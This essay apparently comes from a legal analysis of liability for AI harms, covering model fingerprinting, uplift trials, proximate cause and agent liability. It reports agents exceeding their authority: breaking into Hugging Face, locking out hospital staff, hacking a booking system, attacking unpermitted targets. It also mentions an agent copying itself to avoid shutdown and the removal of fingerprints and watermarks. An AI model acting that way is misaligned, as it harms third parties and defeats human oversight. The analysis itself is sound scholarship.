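Models also differ in ways that nobody intended, such as which words they use most and how they arrange an answer. Sun, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell apart text from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It was right 97.1% of the time on new text, compared with 20% for guessing. The differences persisted when another model rewrote, translated or summarised the text, which makes them harder to remove than a watermark.

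The probability that a particular match is right depends on the other evidence as well as the classifier's 97.1% accuracy. Suppose that the text came from one of the five models, and that the classifier's errors are spread evenly across the four wrong answers. It would then attribute to Claude about 0.7% of the texts that another model wrote. If all five models were equally likely beforehand, a match with Claude would be about 97% likely to be correct. But if other evidence had put the probability that Claude wrote the text at only 1%, the match would raise it to about 57%. That would just satisfy the civil standard of proof, but a defendant's expert would certainly attack the assumptions behind it.

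The weakest of these assumptions is that the list includes the right model, because the classifier has to choose one of its five candidates even if the text came from a sixth. It was also trained on chat answers, not server commands. The Hugging Face investigation required distinguishing two models from the same developer, which the classifier might not do reliably.

Investigators can get better evidence if the agent is still running, because they can question it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) identified 42 versions of language models with more than 95% accuracy by sending as few as eight carefully chosen questions and analysing the replies. This would work well on a suspicious customer service bot, but an operator who expects the questions can block them or replace the model.

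### Does one model derive from another?

Developers often fine-tune someone else's open-weight model, which means training it further on their own data. If a fine-tuned model causes harm, investigators may want to know which model it came from. The tests they can use depend on whether they can examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or can only send it prompts.

Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and Liang (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed tests that investigators can use to check whether two models were trained independently, if they have both sets of weights. Training starts from random numbers, and the order of the units inside each layer is arbitrary. If two models started separately, their units should match no better in the original order than after a random shuffle. There is only a 1 in 100 chance that the original order of two such models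 would match better than all of 99 random shuffles. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models, the tests identified every related pair, and they still worked after extensive fine-tuning. Someone can defeat the simple version by shuffling the units before releasing a copy. A second test still works after such shuffling, but it doesn't give an exact error rate.

Investigators who don't have a suspect model's weights can compare its answers with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) measured how often a suspect model's answers agreed with those of a possible parent, and compared this with how often unrelated models agreed. In tests on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models the method labelled as derived really were, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. That is accurate enough to justify demanding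 the weights, but it would leave considerable room for doubt as the main evidence in a billion-dollar case, particularly since the largest models tested had 4 billion parameters and frontier models are far larger.

A developer can also plant a fingerprint, for example by training its model to give a strange reply to a secret phrase. If a suspect model gives the same reply, it is probably a copy. These fingerprints often survive routine fine-tuning, but they are unreliable against someone trying to evade them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery et al., 2025) describes attacks that completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes while leaving the models useful.

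Distillation is harder to trace than fine-tuning. A distilled model learns from another model's answers, but its weights can start from different random values, so tests that compare weights may find no relationship. A watermark in the original model's answers can help, because the new model can inherit traces of it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) shows that these traces can be detected when only 5% of the new model's training text was watermarked, with a chance of coincidence below 1 in 100,000. But *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan et al., 2025) shows that inherited watermarks can be removed by rewriting the training text or by cancelling the pattern as the new model writes. A developer that deliberately copies a rival's model could use either method.

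### Models on other people's computers

Investigators lose their best evidence, the developer's logs and account records, when an open-weight model runs on a private computer. If the Hugging Face attack had come from a model run this way, there would have been no call like OpenAI's on 20 July. Investigators would have had to find the computer, or a cloud company that had rented one to the attacker. If they found it with the model's files intact, attribution could become easy again. They could compare the files' checksum with that of the published version, and a match would show that the files were identical. If the model had been fine-tuned, the checksum would differ and they would need the weight tests.

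Developers can't make a model traceable by building a watermark into its weights, at least with the methods that Gloaguen, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2025) evaluated in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. They found that the marks did not reliably survive common changes such as fine-tuning, compressing a model or merging it with another. People make these changes for ordinary reasons, without any wish to hide a model's origin.

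The name on a hosted model may not identify which model caused the harm either. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A host may compress a model to save money or change its settings. If the altered version gives dangerous medical advice, Meta could reasonably ask for proof that the published model would have given the same answer.

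A perfect test of derivation might show that a model descends from Alder's, but it wouldn't show whether the dangerous ability came from Alder or from the company that fine-tuned the model, or who ran the model on the night of the attack. If five thousand people had downloaded the same weights, any of them could have run it.

Harm can also be difficult to attribute when a system combines models. OpenAI could separate its two models' actions because its records showed which model powered each agent. But the agents shared their findings, and one GPT-5.6 agent read protected data using a credential from their shared message board. Investigators can use the logs to identify which agent posted the credential and which used it. How to divide responsibility between the two agents is a legal question, and would be harder to answer if they belonged to different companies.

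Better records would help with these combined systems. Dubach suggests recording models' actions, tool use, logins and network traffic with timestamps from a single clock. A deployer could also give each task an identifier that stays with every part of the task as it passes between models. In the hospital case, the contractor's agent might have asked Birch's model to write the repair script and then used Alder's to run it. A log of only the last step would show Alder's model but not Birch's.

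## Would the harm have happened without the model?

After investigators use logs to identify the model involved, a court still has to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. This but-for test is fairly easy to apply when an agent does the damage itself, because investigators can see the command and the lockout that followed. The test is much harder to apply when a person does the damage after taking advice from a model.

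Suppose a man releases a pathogen in an office building and kills sixty people. His laptop contains four months of conversations in which a model from Alder, one of the developers in the extortion example, helped him plan. It also contains three textbooks, a long search history, messages from a friend who used to work in a laboratory, and login details for a model from Alder's rival, Birch. The families sue Alder. (Whether the man's crime relieves Alder of liability is a separate question, about proximate cause.)

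Help from other sources doesn't by itself defeat the families' claim, because a harm can have any number of but-for causes. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court called it a mistake to believe there can be only one. If the man needed help from both the model and his friend, the model was a but-for cause of the deaths. If his friend would have told him everything the model told him, the model was not a but-for cause, even if he used it every day.

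*Doull* itself shows how a careless defendant can win on this point. A nurse practitioner failed to diagnose a blockage in a patient's lungs, and the patient later died. The jury found the nurse practitioner negligent but decided that the negligence had not caused the death, apparently because it believed an expert who said that an earlier diagnosis would have changed nothing. Doctors can give that kind of evidence because they have seen many patients with the same disease. No expert has comparable experience of would-be murderers who had to manage without a chatbot. The man might have studied harder, paid his friend for help, or given up.

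The answer also depends on which models the court assumes were unavailable. If it removes Alder's model but leaves Birch's, Alder can argue that the user would have switched to Birch's. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that made a similar comparison. The company tested whether its new model, Beam, gave beginners more help with a biological weapons plan than a rival model, Kimi K3, and concluded only that neither gave material help. This comparison is sensible when a company is deciding whether a release adds to existing risks, but in court it would let each company defend itself by pointing to the other's model. The early draft of SB 1047 would have ruled out that defence.

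### General and specific causation

Courts have faced a similar problem with toxic substances. Nobody needs a scientific study to show that a car crash broke someone's leg, but if a worker develops cancer twenty years after handling a solvent, the solvent may have caused it or the worker might have developed it anyway. Lawyers therefore distinguish general causation (whether a substance can cause the disease) from specific causation (whether it caused this person's disease).

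The distinction appears in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow but don't have to. Its comment, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, describes the two categories as ways to organise the evidence, not as separate elements that every claimant must prove. Studies of groups can establish general causation, but they can't identify which members fell ill because of the substance unless the disease has no other known cause.

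To prove general causation, the families must show that Alder's model can raise the chance that someone like this man succeeds, and to prove specific causation, they must show that he succeeded because of the model. Alder's own safety tests might be enough to prove general causation, but they provide little evidence of specific causation.

### The doubling of risk

Some courts use group studies to estimate the probability of specific causation. Let p₀ be the chance that a person succeeds without the model, and p₁ the chance with it. The risk ratio is RR = p₁/p₀. If N people use the model, about N × p₁ succeed, but N × p₀ would have succeeded anyway. The share of successes that depended on the model is therefore

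(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = (RR − 1)/RR.

Suppose 20 in every 1,000 people would succeed without the model. If the ratio is 1.5, 30 succeed with it. Ten of those 30 needed the model, so the probability of causation is one third and the families lose. If the ratio is 3, 60 succeed with the model and 40 of them needed it, so the probability is two thirds and the families win. In the hospital outage, 60 patients died where doctors would have expected 20 deaths, so the ratio was also 3 and the probability two thirds.

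The probability passes one half only when the ratio passes 2, so lawyers call this the "doubling of risk" rule. Many courts treat a ratio above 2 as enough for a jury to find specific causation, and some require it. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that Texas law requires a doubling, according to Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog.

The formula assumes that the model caused the difference between the groups, not the greater ability of people who chose to use it. It also assumes that the culprit was similar to the people in the study in skill, how much they used the model and what other help they had.

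The formula also assumes that the model never makes anyone fail who would otherwise have succeeded. If the ratio is again 1.5, but the model's bad advice ruined the plans of 6 of the 20 people who would have succeeded without it, only 14 of the 30 successful users would have succeeded anyway. The other 16, or 53%, needed the model, so the families would win. The formula's answer of one third is therefore a minimum. Families would struggle to prove the higher figure, though, because nobody can attempt the same task for the first time both with and without a model.

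The formula also ignores timing. A model might help someone attack in March instead of June without changing the number of attacks that year. The families of the people killed in March could still argue that the model caused those deaths, particularly if the police might have caught the attacker in April.

The Restatement calls a fixed threshold "usually inappropriate", because evidence about the individual can move the probability in either direction. Suppose the ratio is 1.5, so that 30 people succeed with the model and 20 of them would have succeeded anyway, 12 by relying on an expert friend. If this man's friend knew nothing useful, we can exclude those 12 from the comparison. Of the remaining 18, 10 needed the model, which is 56% (assuming that none of those 10 had an expert friend). Conversely, a ratio of 3 should not be enough if the culprit was a virologist who used the model only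 to correct his spelling.

A strict doubling rule also gives developers poor incentives because the result is all or nothing, as it was for the hospital families. Developers pay for no attacks at a ratio of 1.5 and for every attack at a ratio of 3.

### What the uplift trials found

Researchers have begun to measure these ratios for AI. They use "uplift" to mean how much a model increases a person's chance of completing a task. To measure it, they usually compare people who have a model and the internet with people who have only the internet. Anthropic explains that the internet is the most easily accessible alternative to a model.

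*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 beginners worked on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. They could not ask other people for help, and the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Only 4 of the 77 people with models and 5 of the 76 without completed the main sequence of tasks.

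*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 beginners on computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Models helped far more in this study.

In the cybersecurity study *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people to attack a test network for eight hours. They paired participants with similar experience and gave one member of each pair a coding agent that ran on a DeepSeek model. Everyone gained a foothold in the outer part of the network, but getting into the internal part was much harder.

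| Trial and outcome | With a model | Without | Ratio (95% interval) | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: main sequence of laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | None on the central estimate |
| Hong and colleagues: a typical laboratory task, estimated from all the tasks together | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | 30% (0–62%) |
| Zhang and colleagues: correct answers to biology problems | About 17% | About 5% | About 3.4 | About 71% |
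| Yu and colleagues: finding a weakness inside the internal network | 65% | 15% | 4.3 (roughly 1.5–13) | 77% (31–92%) |

The last column applies the formula to each ratio. The interval for the cybersecurity trial is a rough calculation that ignores the pairing.

The laboratory trial is weak evidence that models don't help, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues estimate an 85.5% probability that models help at all with a typical task, which would easily satisfy a "more likely than not" standard for general causation. But on their central estimate, only 30% of successes would have depended on the model, so a claim based on that average alone would fail on specific causation.

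Zhang and colleagues report that beginners with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), not a risk ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The two ratios are close when success is rare, as it was here, but can differ greatly when it is common. If a model raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%, the odds ratio is 3 and the risk ratio is 1.5. An expert who put the odds ratio into the formula would get two thirds, which is enough to win the case, when the correct result is one third, which is not.

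In one set of problems, everyone received the key published paper in advance. People without models averaged 0.582 and people with models averaged 0.534, which is not a meaningful difference. The result is uncertain because some participants were missing part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. Still, it suggests that a model may add little for someone who already has the right document. Alder would argue the same about the man's three textbooks.

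In the cybersecurity trial, people with the model did much better than either people or the model alone. The same model, working alone, never got into the internal network. However, the highest individual score belonged to someone without a model, so Alder could not be liable merely because an attack was very skilful. The trial is also relevant to accidents, because 15 of the 20 testers with a model attacked at least one target they had no permission to touch, compared with 2 of the 20 without. That is a ratio of 7.5, or a probability of causation of 87%.

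Other trials have measured the quality of written plans. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using models were almost five times more likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol than those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The formula would give a probability of just under 80%, but only for writing the protocol, not carrying it out.

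Trials that grade plans by points are less useful to a court. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists score ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Only the first is above the doubling line, but a plan with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as likely to work. Anthropic later tested Claude Mythos Preview on biologists with PhD-level training. The 12 who used it wrote significantly better plans than the 6 who had only the internet, but their plans still averaged 4.3 errors that would each have guaranteed failure. Nobody in either group produced a complete plan, so there is no ratio of success rates to calculate.

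### From a group average to one culprit

To use any of these trials against Alder, the families would first have to show that the man resembled the participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than beginners do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

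An average over people with different skills can be wrong for all of them. Suppose a model raises beginners' chance of success from 1% to 10%, and experts' from 40% to 44%. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the average success rate rises from 20.5% to 27%, which gives a probability of causation of 24%. But the probability is 90% for a beginner who succeeds and only 9% for an expert. A court that relied on the average would wrongly reject claims by the beginner's victims and overestimate the strength of the case against the supplier of the expert's model.

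Model versions matter too. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations from the 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, even on a step that needed no manual skill. 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, they found, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. According to MCNAIR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment, the company already treats several of its models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help with known biological and chemical weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. Alder could not fairly use a 2025 trial to show that a model from late 2026 made no difference. The families would need a trial of the newer model to show that it did, and might not have one.

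The trials also measure only parts of an attack. Multiplying the effects on separate tasks to estimate the effect on all of them together assumes that the model's help with each task is independent of its help with the others. On that assumption, an expert for the families might argue that a model that makes each of three tasks 1.42 times more likely to succeed makes all three together 1.42³, or about 2.9, times more likely, which gives a probability of causation of 65%. In the trial that produced the 1.42 figure, however, people with models were no more likely to complete the whole sequence.

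The trials compare having a model with not having one, but a negligence claim requires proof that the missing safeguard caused the harm. Suppose that 5% of people like the man would succeed with the internet alone, 15% with a properly protected version of Alder's model, and 17% with the version Alder released. Of every 17 people who succeed with the released version, 12 (71%) would have failed without the model, but only 2 (12%) would have failed with the protected version. The families would therefore win under a strict liability statute that covered harm "caused by" the model, but lose in negligence.

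These numbers are invented, but weak safeguards are a real problem. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants who used models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. That finding would help Alder argue that a further safeguard would have changed nothing, though Alder might be reluctant to tell a court that its industry's protections barely work.

Evidence about the man himself could be much stronger than any uplift trial. Suppose his notes show that he failed for six weeks before he opened his account with Alder, and the logs show that the model then corrected an error in his method and his next attempt worked. If neither the textbooks nor his friend's messages contain the correction, a jury could reasonably conclude that he needed the model, whatever average uplift the trials found. The trials would still help rebut a claim that no model could have been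 useful to a beginner, but they could not prove the case alone.

### Two models that would each have been enough

The but-for test fails when two causes would each have produced the harm alone. The standard example is *Anderson*, a 1920 Minnesota case in which two fires merge and destroy a house. If either fire alone would have destroyed it, neither is a but-for cause, and whoever started them could escape liability. The Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard explains that Section 27 of the Restatement avoids this result by treating each fire as a factual cause.

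The equivalent for AI would be two agents, one using Alder's model and one using Birch's, that independently wipe the same hospital's records at the same moment. If both developers were negligent, the law would treat both as having caused the loss. Sebok writes in *Damages* that under a later Restatement both wrongdoers are liable for all or part of the damages. The Massachusetts court's account of the older American rule suggests that Alder could not avoid liability by showing that Birch had been careful, because the rule also applied when a negligent cause combined with an innocent one.

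This rule doesn't help the families of the sixty people in the office building, because it applies when "multiple acts occur" and the man never used Birch's model. If Alder can show that the man would have switched to Birch's model and succeeded, the but-for test seems to favour Alder. A court might avoid this result by assuming that Birch would have acted carefully and that its model would have refused. But that assumption wouldn't help the families if the man could have used a lawful open-weight model that had no way to refuse.

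He might also have used both models, neither of which contributed enough to pass the doubling test alone. Suppose each has a risk ratio of 1.7, which gives a 41% probability of causation. If their effects add together, the combined ratio is 2.4 and the combined probability is 58%. A Restatement comment, reproduced by Open Casebook, gives a similar example with two solvents and would allow a claim against both manufacturers. If the combined effect is greater than the sum, for example because one model finds the other's mistakes, the families' case is even stronger.

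### "Substantial factor" and "material contribution"

American courts developed the "substantial factor" test partly for cases like the two fires. They also used it in asbestos cases, where a worker may have inhaled fibres from several companies' products and nobody can tell which were necessary to cause the disease. In *Doull*, the patient's family wanted the court to use this test whenever a harm had several possible causes. The court refused, and stopped using the test even where two causes were each sufficient to cause the harm. It ruled that juries in most negligence cases should apply the but-for test.

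The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court thought the "substantial factor" test could be both too strict and too lenient. Suppose Alder's model gave the man one number he could not have found elsewhere. The attack would have failed without it, but a jury might think one number in a four-month project was not substantial. Or suppose the model wrote the whole plan, but he could easily have copied an equally good one from a textbook. A jury might be so impressed by the model's role that it never considered whether he needed the model.

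The leading case on "material contribution" is *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), in which a steelworker developed a lung disease after breathing silica dust from two sources, only one of which involved a breach of duty by his employer. The House of Lords held the employer liable because dust from that source had materially contributed to the disease. The rule makes most sense for harm that builds up over time. It might suit a hospital outage in which an agent's mistake adds nine hours to a ten-hour failure and patients' conditions worsen throughout. It fits the pathogen attack poorly because advice doesn't accumulate as dust does, and the attack depended on whether the man learned enough to succeed.

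SB 1047 and SB 3444 both use the phrase "materially enabled", but no American court seems to have decided what it means in an AI statute. Alder would probably argue that to enable something is to make it possible, so its model did not enable an attack that the man could have carried out anyway. That reading is close to the but-for test. However, the bills refer to harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model, and "materially enabled" would add very little to "caused" if enabling required but-for causation.

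At the other extreme, a court could hold that a model materially enables an attack whenever it is capable of helping with one. This would reduce the test to general causation, and would cover the virologist who used the model only to correct his spelling. The word "materially" seems to rule out this reading.

A more plausible reading is somewhere between these two. The Massachusetts jury instruction that *Doull* replaced required a substantial factor to be "a material and important ingredient in causing the harm". A court could borrow that standard and look at what the model supplied, how much the man relied on it and how hard it would have been to find elsewhere. It would not have to decide whether he would certainly have failed without the model. If the families could show from the logs that the model had written most of his plan, they could win even if the probability that he needed the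 model was only one third. But juries would face the same vagueness that made Massachusetts abandon the instruction.

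## Is the developer responsible when a criminal misuses the model or the model acts unprompted?

Even if the families of the sixty people killed in the office building prove that the attacker could not have made his pathogen without Alder's model, Alder can reply that the attacker released it. No criminal was involved in the hospital outage, but the developer in that case can similarly argue that the agent did something nobody had requested or expected. Both arguments concern proximate cause, the legal limit on a defendant's responsibility.

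Courts apply that limit mainly by considering foreseeability and intervening acts. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of that general kind. It doesn't have to be likely, so a fatal outage with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening is foreseeable if a careful developer would have thought of it. An intervening act is something another person does after the defendant's careless conduct that helps cause the harm. If the act is far enough outside what the defendant should have expected, courts call it a superseding cause, and the defendant isn't liable.

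Judges used to treat most deliberate crimes as superseding causes. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a railway carelessly spilled petrol from a tank car and a man set it alight with a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if he had struck the match to light a cigar, but not if he had meant to start a fire. Courts now more often consider whether the crime was one of the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless, so a security guard who sleeps through a burglary can't escape liability by pointing to the burglar's crime.

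A user's inattention is even less likely to relieve the manufacturer of all liability. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* cites *Benavides v. Tesla*, where Tesla argued that the driver should have stepped in to prevent a fatal crash while Autopilot was on. In 2025, a jury held Tesla liable but put two thirds of the fault on the driver.

### How generally should a court describe the risk?

The result often depends on how specifically a court describes what happened. In the hospital case, the families' lawyers will say, accurately, that an agent did something its developer didn't want, which every developer of a frontier model knows will happen sometimes. The developer's lawyers will say, also accurately, that an agent repairing an update cancelled the passwords on the medication servers of eleven hospitals, which nobody had predicted.

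Lior, in *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines*, prefers the general description. The paper divides AI risks into misuse, malfunction and misalignment, in which a system has goals different from those people gave it. Lior thinks only misalignment makes foreseeability difficult, because experts warn about it but can't predict the particular failure. Lior considers a general description fair because companies know about the problem and release their models anyway. If courts required more detail, companies could cite misalignment to escape liability every time.

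Almost any accident is unforeseeable if a lawyer describes it precisely enough, which is a good argument against requiring a detailed description. But if the developer only has to foresee "some misaligned act", every misaligned act is foreseeable and the test no longer excludes anything. The Restatement (Third) of Torts suggests a level of detail in between. It limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful, so the description depends on which precaution the defendant failed to take.

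If the developer should have made the model wait for approval before it cancelled access to clinical systems, the relevant risk is that an agent will lock out hospital staff before anyone can stop it, and the outage falls within that risk. Suppose instead that the developer's only mistake was not limiting how much computing power an agent could buy, and the agent used the extra power to break into a hospital's network. The break-in would not have happened without the mistake, but if the only reason for a limit was to prevent large bills, a court would probably find the break-in too remote.

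Rane argues that what a reasonable developer would have expected depends largely on the developer's own testing. People can't predict a model's behaviour by intuition, as they often can another person's. The companies best able to investigate that behaviour have little incentive to do so, because a company that finds a dangerous tendency will struggle to call the resulting harm unforeseeable. In principle the law already deals with this by judging developers on what they should have foreseen rather than what they did foresee, but the families would still have to show what the missing tests would have found.

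Rane proposes that courts presume AI is less predictable than people and unsuitable for decisions that could seriously harm someone. A developer could rebut this with published analyses of the model's behaviour and independent tests on realistic uses. This would favour developers that had tested thoroughly over those that had tested very little. But the presumption seems too broad for hospitals, where almost every decision could harm someone and a well-tested agent might be safer than a tired administrator.

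### Crimes committed with a model's help

If Alder was careless in leaving out a filter for weapons requests, the attacker's crime is unlikely to relieve it of liability, because such a filter is meant to stop people like him. Alder's better argument is that it had no duty to protect strangers from its customers' crimes. American law usually imposes such a duty only if the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the criminal, or if the defendant's own conduct increased the danger. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable for an assault on a tenant in a hallway, because the landlord had let security lapse while crime in the building rose. Alder has no such relationship with the people in the office building, so their families would have to argue that the model made the attack more likely.

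The closest precedents favour Alder. Bombers used fertiliser ingredients to kill six people at the World Trade Center in 1993 and 168 in Oklahoma City in 1995. Federal appeals courts rejected lawsuits against the manufacturers, partly because they considered the bombings superseding causes. In 2003, however, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims against airlines and Boeing over the attacks of 11 September 2001. The judge reasoned that a deliberate crash was a foreseeable danger of careless passenger screening and weak cockpit doors.

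The difference seems to be that fertiliser is for growing crops, whereas screening and cockpit doors are supposed to stop hijackers. Alder's model is a general-purpose product, like fertiliser, but its filters are more like cockpit doors, so the families would do better to base their claim on the filters. The model may also have turned published information into a usable protocol, which the bombers had to do for themselves. And Alder ran every request on its own servers for four months, so it had many chances to refuse. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer has no such chance and is in much the same position as the fertiliser manufacturers.

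The number of users also affects foreseeability. Suppose Alder has 200 million users and one in ten million wants to commit mass murder. Alder should expect about twenty such users, even though any particular user is almost certainly harmless. Victims of gun crime made a similar argument in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), but New York's highest court rejected it, partly because the guns had passed through several dealers between the manufacturer and the criminal. The argument is somewhat stronger against Alder because it deals with its users directly.

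### Two Supreme Court decisions on aiding and abetting

Developers will probably also cite two recent unanimous decisions of the US Supreme Court. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their platforms and for recommending its content. They relied on a federal statute that imposes liability on anyone who aids and abets an act of terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The Court held that liability under the statute required conscious and culpable participation in the attack. The companies knew that the Islamic State used their platforms, but they had treated it much like any other user and had no particular connection with the attack.

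In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gun companies, alleging that they supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. A federal statute protects gun manufacturers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns, unless they knowingly broke a law on gun sales and the violation proximately caused the harm. Mexico argued that the companies had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales. The Court found that the complaint didn't plausibly allege this, because it described indifference to the dealers' conduct rather than participation in particular illegal sales.

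Neither decision settles a negligence claim against Alder. Both depended on statutory aiding and abetting, which requires knowing help, and negligence doesn't. In the gun case, the Court didn't need to rule on proximate cause. That case also involved a special statute Congress passed to protect gun manufacturers, which suggests that ordinary tort law was a real threat to them. AI developers have no equivalent protection, though SB 3444 in Illinois would have come close.

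*Taamneh* could still help Alder argue that it had no duty to cut off customers whom it discovered using its model for illegal ends. The Court remarked that the relatives had identified no such duty for communication companies. The families would reply that Twitter carried other people's messages, while Alder's model wrote the answers. They might also have a claim for aiding and abetting if Alder's staff had read the conversations, understood the plan and left the account open. That claim would be much weaker if an automated filter had flagged the conversations and no employee had looked at them.

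### The chatbot suicide suits

Courts have begun to face these questions in suits over suicides, where the intervening act is the victim's own. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause in negligence cases, but they made exceptions, for example when the defendant had custody of the victim or a similar duty of care. A California appeals court described another exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), for cases where the defendant's negligence caused a mental condition that made the suicidal impulse uncontrollable. California's Supreme Court held in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) that pastors had no duty to refer a suicidal man they had counselled to a psychiatrist. A chatbot company could compare its product to those pastors, although they hadn't designed a commercial product to keep the man talking.

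In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot based on a television character. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge accepted that releasing the service could create a foreseeable risk, and therefore a duty of care, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. But at that stage a judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true, so the judge didn't decide whether the chatbot caused the death. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, which left that question open.

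The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California state court that August. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It answered that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had misused it by getting around its safeguards.

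Those answers combine two separate defences. The claim that he was already at risk is mainly about cause in fact, since he might have died anyway. The claim of misuse is about proximate cause and seems weaker, because a company that builds safeguards for suicidal users must expect some of those users to try to get around the safeguards. If the allegation about flagged messages is true, the parents wouldn't have to rely on OpenAI's general knowledge that some users might be suicidal, because its records already pointed to their son.

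No court seems to have ruled on causation in *Raine*. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI faced a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance.

### Can an agent's act leave nobody liable?

When a model acts unprompted, the developer may have no wrongdoer to blame. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission. An engineer who tells an agent to break into a bank has that intent, but it would be hard to show that any person intended OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. The statute lets some victims sue the hacker for damages, but it expressly rules out suits over the negligent design of software.

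Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc (2026) quotes him from a Bloomberg report in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. His argument is a problem for the White House, which opposes new rules partly because it thinks existing liability works better. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate".

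Weil's point is clearest when the agent replaces an employee. If a human administrator at the IT contractor broke into a rival's network to finish a job faster, the contractor could be liable even if it had trained and supervised the administrator well. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. An agent is not a legal person and can't commit a wrong of its own, so the rule doesn't apply. If the contractor and the developer both took reasonable care, the rival may have no claim. The contractor could therefore reduce its liability by giving its riskiest work to an agent.

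Several scholars would close this gap by extending existing law. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes attributing an agent's conduct to identifiable people or companies through rules that already cover employees, corporations and electronic contracts. It also lists factors for deciding when to treat the conduct as intentional. Lior would apply *respondeat superior* to whoever was best able to monitor and guide the agent. At first that would often be the developer, but as agents became common it would more often be the operator.

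These proposals differ over agents that depart from their instructions. An employer usually isn't liable for a "frolic", in which an employee abandons the job for private ends, but is liable for a "detour", a minor departure from the job. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies the same distinction to an agent that drifts from its task, and proposes using the log of the agent's interactions to find where it departed from what the user had authorised. Lior would not make the distinction, because under Lior's proposal the principal is responsible for everything the agent does.

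The choice would probably make little difference in most of the incidents so far. Axios describes an Australian case in which a user asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. It used a forbidden method to do its job, and employers are often liable when employees do that. Similarly, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test. A true frolic would be an agent pursuing some aim of its own, such as copying itself to other computers to avoid a shutdown. Safety researchers worry most about that kind of misalignment, so Lior's rule seems better than one under which nobody would have to pay for the harm it causes.

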